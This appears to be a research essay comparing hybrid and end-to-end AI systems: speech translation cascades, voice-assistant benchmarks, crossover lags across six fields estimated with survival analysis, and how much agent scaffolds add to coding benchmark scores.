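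The evidence for the older arguments about errors, tone and delay was mixed. Speech LLMs generally handled noisy recordings better than cascades did. The recognisers in cascades often transcribed words that nobody had said, and the language models, which had no access to the audio, repeated or amplified the mistakes. Cascades lose the tone of voice, but they still did better on emotional speech than every speech LLM except Qwen3-Omni.

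Speed depended more on the particular model than on whether the system was a cascade or a single model. Qwen3-Omni, a speech large language model (LLM), and a cascade containing an LLM were both slow, while Voxtral, also a speech LLM, was up to 33 times faster than either.

### The IWSLT entries of 2025 and 2026

In the simultaneous track, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues chose a cascade for 2026 because cascades had performed best in 2025. Their 2025 system had a much shorter delay than the winner, but human judges clearly preferred the winner's slower, better translations. Speed may therefore help direct models less than their supporters expected.

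The choice of design also depended on the languages. *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission* (Macháček and Polák, 2025) describes an entry to the 2025 simultaneous track that used a direct model from Czech into English and cascades from English into German, Chinese and Japanese. Both designs were based on the speech model Whisper, which can translate into English but not out of it.

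The direct approach had a stronger entry in 2026. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission* (2026) reports that a direct model, Canary, beat the organisers' cascade on development data at the same or a shorter delay when translating from English into German and Italian, and from Czech into English. However, that cascade was a baseline with a fairly small language model, not the strongest competitor. At least two other teams entered cascades in this track, according to the references in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026).

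Cascades still translated long recordings better than single models. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on scientific talks, for a competition track in which one system has to transcribe, translate, summarise and answer questions. Before any further training, the cascade scored 80.8 for translation on COMET, another neural quality measure, and the single model scored 68.7. The single model had trouble with the length of the talks, and its word error rate in transcription was 53.4%, against 5.9% for the cascade. But it was better at answering questions and summarising, and the team made a further-trained version of it their main entry.

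A single model also did better at the related task of estimating translation quality. *HydraQE* (2026) describes a network that does this directly from the original speech. The network outperformed baselines that first transcribe the speech and then use the text.

Cascades did better than direct models in the 2025 evaluation, both overall and in the simultaneous track. The 2026 papers compare systems on development data and against baselines, so they show that direct models were competitive in some language pairs, but not that they had overtaken cascades.

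### Voice assistants

Engineers face a similar choice with voice assistants. In a cascade, a recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio. A half-cascade is between the two, with a language model that takes in audio directly but writes text for a synthesiser to speak.

In May 2026, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published *EVA-Bench*, which tested all three on 213 scenarios in airline customer service, healthcare staff services and IT support. In each scenario, a simulated caller with a fixed goal, such as rebooking a flight, talked to an assistant that could look up and change records. Each assistant attempted every scenario five times, and the researchers reran conversations in which the caller had made a mistake.

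A conversation passes the accuracy test if the final records are exactly right and the assistant stays sufficiently faithful to its instructions and information and says details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passes the experience test if the assistant speaks at the right times, keeps its replies short enough and makes progress.

| Type | Systems | Accuracy pass rate | Faithfulness | Turn-taking |
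|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 7 | 21–50% | 0.27–0.75 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Half-cascade | 2 | 27–43% | 0.29–0.44 | 0.02–0.42 |
| Speech-to-speech | 3 | 16–47% | 0.13–0.36 | 0.82–0.83 |

*Lowest and highest results from Bogavelli and colleagues. The last two columns are average scores from 0 to 1.*

The most accurate cascade, built around GPT-5.4, passed 50% of conversations on accuracy but fewer than 1% on experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, passed 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. The accuracy difference is within the margin of error, so GPT-Realtime-1.5 was the better assistant overall. No system passed more than half of the conversations on both measures.

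The cascades' main weakness was delay. The three most accurate ones took over five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool. Two others replied in less than 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. Delay is thus a much bigger problem for cascades in conversation than in the IWSLT simultaneous track, where judges preferred a slower system.

Error propagation was also a problem. Across the seven cascades, the share of tasks completed correlated closely with the share of names, codes and dates that the recogniser got right (r = 0.93). One wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes the word error rate but can make the task impossible.

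Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 scenarios with a French accent and coffee-shop noise. When the accent and noise were combined, the cascades' average task completion fell by 19 percentage points, while the speech-to-speech systems' average stayed within five points of its original level. Two of the cascades were affected much less than the others.

These results don't isolate the effect of the design, because most of the systems use different language models and different software to detect when the caller has finished speaking. The closest comparison is between a cascade and a half-cascade that both use Gemini 3 Flash. The cascade passed 49% of conversations on accuracy and the half-cascade 43%, so giving the model the audio directly showed no advantage.

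A system that receives the speaker's tone as input also won't necessarily reproduce it. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) tested how well translated speech conveyed what the speaker meant to do by speaking. The best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale.

### The five dates

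For speech translation, a hybrid here means a cascade whose recogniser and translator both rely on neural networks.

| Event | Date | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | About 2016 | Neural systems overtook phrase-based ones in text translation that year | Inferred from text translation; earlier if a neural recogniser with a phrase-based translator counts |
| End-to-end debut | 2016 | First published direct model | 2017 or 2018 if a proof of concept doesn't count |
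| Crossover | Not yet | Cascades led again at IWSLT in 2024 and 2025 | 2020 if a lead of 0.24 BLEU in one condition counts; similar language models now give almost equal results |
| Deployment | Unclear | *SpeechT* still lists better production quality as an advantage of cascades in 2025 | OpenAI has offered speech-to-speech models for voice assistants since 2024 |
| Hybrid exit | Not yet | Several teams entered cascades at IWSLT in 2026 | None for research; products are harder to survey |

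The lag from hybrid win to crossover is at least ten years so far. It would be four years if the narrow win by a direct system in 2020 counted as the crossover, but cascades later regained the lead. Speech recognition and text translation had no comparable reversal after their crossovers. In speech translation, progress on text-only language models kept improving one half of the cascade, and engineers could use each new model without retraining the other half.

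## Whether the cases share a sequence and a lag

The six cases share neither a sequence nor a lag. In text translation, object detection and Go, an end-to-end system overtook the hybrids about two years after the hybrids' win. In speech recognition it took eight years. In chess and speech translation, no end-to-end system has overtaken the hybrids yet, after six and ten years respectively. An average of the four finished cases would therefore understate how long hybrids last.

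### The dates side by side

| Case | Hybrid win | End-to-end debut | Crossover | Deployment | Hybrid exit | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 2019 | Not before 2023 | 8 |
| Text translation | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | Not before 2017 | 2 |
| Object detection | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 | About 2016 | 2016–2020 | 2 |
| Go | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 at the latest | Unclear | 2 |
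| Chess | 2020 | 2017 | Not yet | 2018 | Not yet | 6+ |
| Speech translation | About 2016 | 2016 | Not yet | Unclear | Not yet | 10+ |
| *Strict rule:* object detection | 2013 | 2020 | 2024 | Unclear | Not yet | 11 |
| *Strict rule:* Go | 2015 | 2014 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 11+ |
| *Strict rule:* chess | 2017 | 2024 at the latest | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 9+ |

*Lags run from hybrid win to crossover, in calendar years. A plus sign marks a case still open in December 2026.*

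The first six rows use a lenient rule, which treats game-tree search as a general method and non-maximum suppression (NMS) as a leftover part. The strict rule counts both as hand-built parts that end-to-end learning has to replace before a takeover counts. The other three cases have the same results under both rules.

Under the lenient rule, the completed lags are 2, 2, 2 and 8 years. Under the strict rule, they are 2, 8 and 11 years, and three cases are still unfinished after 9, 10 and 11 years. Reclassifying NMS alone adds nine years to the lag in object detection, more than the six-year difference between the lags in text translation and speech recognition. Starting the count with the neural language models of 2007 would also lengthen the lag in text translation from two years to nine.

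The date of the speech crossover is also less certain than a single year suggests. In a revised version of their LibriSpeech comparison, Lüscher and colleagues report that their best hybrid had word error rates of 2.3% on the clean test set and 5.0% on the harder one. Park and colleagues' end-to-end model did worse on both, at 2.5% and 5.8%, so the 2019 date depends on Switchboard. In April 2020, *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2*, from the same university as the hybrid, still described hybrids as state of the art on both LibriSpeech and Switchboard. A date before 2017 is hard to defend, because Chiu and colleagues wrote in December 2017 that no earlier model of their type had beaten a state-of-the-art recogniser on a large-vocabulary task.

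*From Feature to Paradigm* (2018) says neural systems for text translation reached the state of the art in 2015, a year earlier than the table does. The competition results support the table's date of 2016. By 2017, Edinburgh's neural systems had tied for first in 11 of 12 translation directions among entries that used only the competition's data, according to *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017).

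### A six-step sequence

If the takeovers had a common shape, it might look like this:

1. Replacement: a network takes over one part of a hand-built system.
2. Rescoring: a network re-ranks the system's outputs.
3. Losing debut: an end-to-end system does the full task, but worse than the best hybrid.
4. Combination: systems that join a hybrid to an end-to-end model lead for a time.
5. Crossover: an end-to-end system wins on its own.
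6. Clean-up: the leftover parts go.

| Step | Speech recognition | Text translation | Object detection | Go | Chess | Speech translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | After the end-to-end debut | Yes |
| Rescoring | Yes | Yes | Merged with replacement | Skipped | Skipped | No clear example |
| Losing debut | Yes | Yes | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Yes |
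| Combination | After the crossover | Yes, briefly | Skipped | Arguably | Yes, and still leading | No clear example |
| Crossover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reached | Not reached |
| Clean-up | Partial | Partial | NMS remains | Search remains | Not reached | Not reached |

*Under the lenient rule.*

Text translation fits the sequence best, although its steps overlapped. The same 2014 paper reported using a neural network to rescore an older system's translations and introduced a purely neural system that did not beat the best older system. In the 2016 competition, the combined Russian–English system did well even as purely neural systems took the lead in most other translation directions.

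Speech recognition had every step, but in a different order. *Have best of both worlds* (Ye, Mazalov and colleagues, 2021) describes running a hybrid first and an end-to-end model second. The two systems made different mistakes, and the combination made 8–10% fewer word errors than either alone. It came two years after the crossover, so it wasn't a step towards it.

The sequence also leaves out the hybrids' false start in the 1990s. According to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), most hybrid speech systems of that time modelled each sound without regard to its neighbours, and Gaussian systems that accounted for neighbouring sounds became dominant.

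Object detection and Go went almost directly from replacement to crossover. R-CNN's network scored regions that a hand-built program had proposed, so replacement and rescoring happened at the same time. AlphaGo Master could count as a combination, because it used AlphaGo Zero's network design with hand-made inputs and playouts. Under the strict rule, the Go systems that count are networks without search, which lost when they first appeared in 2014 and have never reached the crossover.

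Chess reversed the sequence. Its end-to-end programs were already competing for the lead when Stockfish replaced one part with a network.

Replacement is the only step that all six cases share. This is expected, because a field without a hybrid stage, such as image classification, has no lag to measure. The clean-up is unfinished in every case. The most useful question for a forecaster is whether end-to-end systems that lose to hybrids at first go on to overtake them. They did in speech recognition and text translation, but in speech translation they only came close to a tie before the cascades pulled ahead again.

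### Counting the unfinished cases

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of hybrids still ahead $t$ years after their win. At each lag $t_i$ with a crossover, $d_i$ is the number of crossovers and $n_i$ is the number of hybrids that had lasted that long. Chess counts towards $n_i$ up to year six and speech translation up to year ten.

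| Years since hybrid win | Hybrids that lasted this long | What happens | Share still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Crossovers in text translation, object detection and Go | 3/6 = 50% |
| 6 | 3 | Chess is still open and drops out | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | Crossover in speech recognition | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |
| 10 | 1 | Speech translation is still open and drops out | 25% |

The four finished cases, which exclude chess and speech translation, have a median lag of two years and an average of 3.5. On their own, they would suggest that only 25% of hybrids survive the second year and none survive the eighth. With all six cases, the share still ahead stays at exactly half from year two to year eight, so the median could be anywhere in that range. The average rises to 5.5 years, even though this figure counts only the first ten years after each win.

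Hybrid systems last much longer under the strict rule. The share of hybrids still ahead is 83% after two years, 67% after eight and 33% after eleven. Their median survival is eleven years, compared with eight for the three finished cases alone.

The method assumes that a crossover is final and that the open cases have the same prospects as the finished ones had at the same age. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because the lead has alternated between hybrid and end-to-end systems in speech translation, and chess may have a feature that keeps hybrids ahead permanently. The calculation can't distinguish cases where the crossover is late from cases where it will never happen.

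### How much six famous cases can show

Six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the crossover happens within two years. It did in three of them, and even if the six were a random sample of independent fields, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 12% to 88%.

The cases aren't a random sample, because they are famous. A quick, dramatic takeover such as AlphaGo's attracts papers and press coverage, while a hybrid that works in a factory for fifteen years gets little of either. This probably makes the lags look too short. Some selection also runs in the other direction, since chess and speech translation are interesting partly because the contest between hybrid and end-to-end systems has lasted so long in both.

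Small changes to the list can change the median considerably. If the list also included two obscure fields in which hybrids had led for ten years and still did, the median under the lenient rule would be eight years. If it instead included semantic segmentation and stereo matching, with rough lags of three years each, the median would be three years.

The cases also influenced one another. All six end-to-end debuts under the lenient rule fall between 2014 and 2017, although the hybrid wins range from 2011 to 2020. Faster hardware, larger datasets and better training methods may have made end-to-end systems possible in every field at about the same time. If so, the lag would depend largely on how early a field's hybrid happened to win, which would explain speech recognition's extra four-year wait for a working end-to-end system.

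Methods and people also moved between the fields. Speech recognition researchers borrowed attention from translation, and Chiu and colleagues also borrowed word pieces and the use of several attention patterns in parallel. Quoc Le co-wrote both the 2014 sequence-to-sequence translation paper and SpecAugment.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the cost of such dependence. If $n$ cases all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

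$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation between these lags, but a value of 0.5 would reduce six cases to 1.7. They may be closer to a single observation of what happened to AI in the 2010s than to six observations of how hybrids end.

### What might make a lag long or short

The amount of paired training data (inputs together with their correct outputs) is the best-supported explanation, because researchers varied it within a field. Lüscher and colleagues found a much larger gap between hybrid and end-to-end speech recognisers when they trained them on 100 hours of speech than on 960. Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation overtook phrase-based translation at about 15 million words of English–Spanish training data. Google's early win in speech recognition also fits, since its model learned from 13 times as much speech as LibriSpeech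 contains. But a shortage of data can't explain chess, where programs can generate as many games as their computers have time to play.

Hybrids can also train their components on separate data sources, such as plain text for a language model. This advantage matters most when paired data is scarce, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of the shortage. Both the advantage and the shortage are present in speech recognition, text translation and speech translation. Back-translation may have shortened the lag in text translation by turning plain text into sentence pairs. Prabhavalkar and colleagues leave open whether separating the acoustic and language models reduces accuracy, because their training goals differ, or improves it, because the language model can use extra text.

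Limits on delay and cost seem to affect when end-to-end systems are deployed more than when they overtake hybrids on benchmarks. These limits kept hybrids in speech products after end-to-end systems had overtaken them, but were a smaller obstacle in text translation. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, October 2016) compared neural and phrase-based systems in 30 translation directions and concluded that neural systems were already fast enough for production. Google switched to neural translation the next month.

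Whether a time limit favours a hybrid depends on whether its hand-built part saves computation or adds to it. In chess, the limit favours the hybrid because its small network leaves more time for search. In fast object detectors, a limit can work against the hand-built part, non-maximum suppression (NMS), because NMS itself takes time.

Public competitions can't explain why the lags differ, because all six fields had competitions, shared benchmarks or public matches, and their lags still range from two years to more than ten. Prabhavalkar and colleagues credit evaluation campaigns with pushing speech research forward, so competitions may have shortened every lag. Or they may only have made the crossovers easier to date. To find out, we would need to compare these fields with one that had none of these.

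Go and chess both have exact simulators. Under the lenient rule, Go crossed over after two years and chess still hasn't after six, so a simulator alone doesn't produce a long lag. Under the strict rule, neither has crossed over. This suggests that a simulator better explains why search survives than how long hand-written knowledge lasts. Speech translation has no simulator and hasn't crossed over after ten years, so something else must also be able to cause a long lag.

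With five explanations and six cases, it is easy to find a combination that fits. The evidence still shows that competitions don't account for the differences and that scarce data isn't the only cause of long lags. It can't show how much of the delay in language tasks came from scarce pairs and how much from the value of separate data.

### Hybrids between generations

Researchers in business and economics have studied hybrids in older industries. In *Intergenerational Hybrids*, Furr and Snow (2015) looked at carburettor manufacturers when a new technology threatened their product. They found two benefits to making products that mix two generations of technology, although some earlier work had treated such products as signs of a badly run company. Firms that made hybrids learned things from the new technology that improved their old products (spillbacks), and they later made better products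 of the new generation (spillforwards).

AI has clear examples of spillbacks. *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2* describes how SpecAugment, a method from end-to-end recognition, improved a hybrid without a larger model or longer training. *Frame-level SpecAugment for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hybrid ASR Systems* (2020) reports a similar experiment with 6,000 to 25,000 hours of speech per language. Word error rates fell by a relative 0.5% to 4.5%, about the same gain as doubling the training data. Stockfish's use of Leela's evaluations is probably a more valuable spillback.

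It is harder to prove that work on hybrid systems helped build the end-to-end systems that followed. Edinburgh's translation group built strong statistical systems before its neural ones won, and Google used a conventional recogniser to prepare training data for its end-to-end model. But these cases don't show that either team would have done worse without the hybrid stage.

A stronger claim is that an old technology improves faster because a new one threatens it. Historians call this the "sailing ship effect", after the idea that competition from steam led to better sailing ships in the 19th century. The history is disputed. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, found no sign of the effect in sailing ships. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, describe a contest of about 60 years between sail and steam that led to unexpectedly large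 advances in sail. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, offer some support for the effect. They report a burst of innovation in the carburettor industry when it was threatened, which they call a "last gasp".

*The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) examines whether firms deliberately speed up work on an old technology when a new one threatens it. Showing this effect requires comparing the old technology's rate of improvement with its earlier rate, because it might have kept improving at the same pace without the threat.

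Neither translation nor speech recognition offers good evidence that end-to-end rivals prompted extra effort on older systems. Rico Sennrich's lecture slides *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) allow a rough comparison for translation, with Edinburgh's English–German results over four years on one fixed test. The best statistical system scored 20.3 BLEU in 2013, 20.9 in 2014, 22.0 in 2015 and 22.1 in 2016, when the neural system scored 24.7. The largest gain came in 2015, a year after the first large end-to-end translators appeared, but it was due to a syntax-based system that had already been improving. In speech recognition, the best hybrid's error rate on Switchboard fell from 8.3% to 6.6% after 2018, but some of that progress may have come from borrowed methods.

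Research on older industries also helps to explain why a field can have a clear crossover to end-to-end learning even when the disappearance of hybrid systems is late or hard to date. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, argue that because customers have different needs, a firm can sensibly keep an old technology and retreat to the customers it still suits. Similarly, hybrid speech recognisers lasted in products that needed easy customisation, and phrase-based translation kept its advantage longest in languages with little data.

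### "The Bitter Lesson" and its missing timetable

The best-known argument that hand-built parts eventually lose is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps right away. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, keep improving after the hand-built knowledge has stopped helping.

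This claim is about direction. On timing, Sutton writes that much more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", that language processing changed "gradually over decades", and that Go followed chess 20 years later. These remarks fit any lag in the table. Chess and speech translation don't refute the claim, because a general method may still win later and the finished cases don't show how long "eventually" is.

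The essay also shows that what counts as a general method changes over time. Sutton counts hidden Markov models among the successful general methods, because in the 1970s they beat speech recognisers built on hand-coded knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Forty years later, they were the hand-built structure that end-to-end systems removed. Sutton also treats search as general, which agrees with the lenient rule for Go. However, Stockfish's many hand-written rules about which moves to search are closer to the knowledge that Sutton warns against.

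The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that human design has moved to choosing the network's architecture, assembling and labeling the training data, and planning the training. Convolutional networks, for example, build in the human insight that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He also wants the comparison to include the total cost, such as the computation and electricity that learning requires.

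Sutton's essay already gives part of the answer. In it, he acknowledges that vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, and he advises building in methods for discovering things while leaving out the discoveries themselves. The cases give this distinction some support. Convolution was useful in object detection, stereo matching and Go, whereas Crazy Stone's collection of stone patterns was useful only in Go. Human design did move, as Brooks says, but much of it went into methods that several fields could share.

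The objection about cost is harder to answer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, says the wider debate has relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Chess at least provides measured results, with Stockfish, a hybrid with a small network, beating a more fully learned program in nine finals under fixed time limits. Cheaper computation may eventually reverse that result, but it also lets Stockfish search more positions. Sutton's argument is therefore a reason to expect hand-built parts to become less common, but it doesn't establish when this will happen or that any particular part will disappear.

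## Agent scaffolding: what it adds as models improve

An elaborate scaffold now improves little on a simple one when a strong language model has to fix a well-described bug. On longer and more open-ended work, it can still add several percentage points, and an unsuitable scaffold can nearly halve a strong model's score. Agents are hybrids like the systems in the six cases, but the boundary between their trained and hand-written parts is easier to move. Developers can shift a decision from code to the model by deleting some of the code and rewriting a prompt, without training anything.

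### What a scaffold consists of

A language model on its own only produces text, so a scaffold runs it in a loop:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task, its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run.
3. The scaffold checks that it permits the action, carries it out and adds the result to the history.
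4. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the path from the environment to the model's reply as

$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the raw output of the environment, $\mu_t$ is the scaffold's memory, $g$ is the goal, $o_t$ is the cleaned-up observation and $c_t$ is the prompt. The model $M$ appears only in the last formula, where it generates the reply $y_t$. Hand-written code determines the model's input and what happens to its reply.

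Most scaffolds have further parts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built a scaffold called NanoHarness with five parts that they could switch on and off separately:

- *Tools*: functions for reading, writing, editing and finding files, in addition to ordinary shell commands.
- *Context compression*: the scaffold saves very long outputs to a file and leaves only a preview in the prompt. When the history gets too long, it shortens old messages or asks a model for a summary.
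- *Planning*: the model keeps a to-do list with at most one item in progress, and the scaffold reminds it to update the list.
- *Sub-agents*: separate runs of the model, each with an empty history and a restricted set of tools, do part of the work and send back a report.
- *Skills*: written advice on jobs such as diagnosing a failed build, which the model loads only when it needs it.

Many scaffolds also retry failed steps, and some check the work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a scaffold called Mingbird on small models. Mingbird runs six automatic checks before it accepts the model's signal that the task is finished.

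Scaffolds differ greatly in size. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the length of the instructions and tool descriptions that three coding scaffolds send with every step. Anthropic's Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), the open-source OpenCode sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

### One bug, two scaffolds

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on the date one year after 29 February. Agentless, a scaffold from July 2024, takes the report through a fixed workflow with three phases, which *Agentless* (2024) describes:

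1. *Localisation.* The code asks the model which of the project's files look suspicious, and a text-similarity search adds more candidates. The code then shows the model the relevant parts of those files and asks for the exact functions or lines to change.
2. *Repair.* The code supplies those lines and asks for several alternative patches.
3. *Validation.* The code asks for tests that reproduce the crash and selects the best of them. It runs that test and the project's existing ones on the patches, and submits the patch that ranks highest.

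The model answers narrow questions but never chooses what to do next. *PatchPilot* (2025) notes that if every patch fails validation, the workflow can't go back and look for the cause elsewhere.

mini-SWE-agent gives the model the bug report and a shell. The model might search for the code that adds a year, read that file, write a short script that triggers the crash, change the code and run the tests. If a test fails, it can try a different file. The scaffold runs each command and adds the output to one continuous history. Its core loop is only 100 lines long, according to Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*.

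| Decision | Agentless | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the work | Code | Model |
| Which files to read | Model, mostly from a list, when the code asks | Model, at any time |
| Whether to reproduce the bug first | Code | Model |
| How many patches to try | Code | Model |
| Which tests to run | Code | Model |
| Which patch to submit | Code, from test results | Model |
| When to stop | Code, after the last phase | Model, within a step limit |

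SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, already used a loop in 2024, with special tools for viewing and editing files, but the fixed workflow of Agentless did better at that time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with hidden tests. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 23.2% of the issues and Agentless 38.8%. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of SWE-agent with better tools solved 49.0%, Agentless 50.8%, and OpenHands, which also runs a loop, 53.0%. A better model had made it reasonable to let the model decide the order of the work.

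The SWE-agent developers say they simplified their scaffold for the same reason. In 2024 they put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces, but a year later, with more capable models, they found much of this unnecessary. The SWE-bench team now uses the simplified version, mini-SWE-agent, to compare models on equal terms.

### Less need for scaffolds, or a ceiling?

Guo and colleagues' June 2026 survey seems to show that scaffolds matter much less than they used to. GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, a difference of 15.6 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores on scaffolds from outside Anthropic range from 73.2% to 77.6%, a difference of only 4.4 points.

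But those Claude scores come from two models. Opus 4 scored 73.2%, and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and 77.6%. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4 scored 67.6%, a difference of 5.6 points between its two scores. For Opus 4.5, the difference between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands is 0.8 points if the model reasons at length in mini-SWE-agent, and 3.2 points if it uses a medium setting. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold.

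A narrower range is also partly a matter of arithmetic. A scaffold can't add 15 points to a model that already solves 90% of the tasks. A fairer measure is the share of the simple scaffold's failures that a richer one removes:

$$\frac{s_{\text{rich}} - s_{\text{simple}}}{100 - s_{\text{simple}}}$$

Hu and colleagues list leaderboard results for the same scaffolds with successive Claude models, which make it possible to calculate this share:

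| Gain over mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mini-SWE-agent's own score* | *52.8%* | *64.9%* | *67.6%* |
| SWE-agent with better tools | 10.4 points (22% of failures) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | – |
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | – |

In the first comparison, the gain in points falls by almost half, but the share of failures removed falls only from 22% to 17%, so most of the apparent decline is a ceiling effect. In the other two, that share falls by over 40%, which suggests that the stronger model needed less help. These are leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, so prompts and other settings may differ.

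Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent carries out tasks on a command line, are evidence against a general decline. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. The best of these scores are about as high as those of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but the ranges are several times wider. Developers choose which scaffolds to enter and can tune them for the test, so the ranges may overstate the difference an ordinary user would notice.

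Changing the model usually matters at least as much as changing the scaffold. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

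### Bug fixing and open-ended work

Hu and colleagues tested whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the two scaffolds almost tied, solving 34.3% and 33.7% of the issues. A ceiling effect can't explain that tie, because both agents failed on about two thirds of the issues.

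The pattern was less regular in the DeepSeek family. OpenCode helped the weakest model only a little and the middle ones more. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex scaffold before it benefits from one, and that it later becomes good enough not to need one. However, the differences are small, since 2.7 points on 300 issues is about eight issues.

The trend went the other way on two benchmarks with more open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent writes a complete program that must behave like an existing one. In GitTaskBench, it works out how to use an existing code repository for a practical task. OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models on ProgramBench, and on GitTaskBench it helped only models that were strong enough. Bug fixing usually means changing a few functions, and developers may have trained recent models specifically for it, which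 would reduce the need for a scaffold there.

NanoHarness shows which parts produced the gains on ProgramBench:

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *Score without changes* | *42.9* | *45.1* |
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
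| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Planning and skills helped less, and general-purpose sub-agents made results worse. Context compression cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but it probably removed requirements they needed later.

The useful parts mainly improved how the agent explored. When Qwen3.7-Max had to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another program, NanoHarness raised the number of times it ran the original before writing its own version from three to 45. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and cut the step limit from the usual 1,000 to 300. Both changes may have made help with organisation more valuable.

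### How much of the difference is chance

Agents don't behave identically each time, so a difference in results between two scaffolds may only reflect variation between runs. Liu and Han checked this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeating some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same agent again. Switching models changed 26%.

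No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it passed between 93.1% and 95.1% with each of the three scaffolds. The easier tasks left little room for a difference, but the hard ones left more, since each run failed seven to nine of them. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code changed the result for Claude Opus 5 by at most one task.

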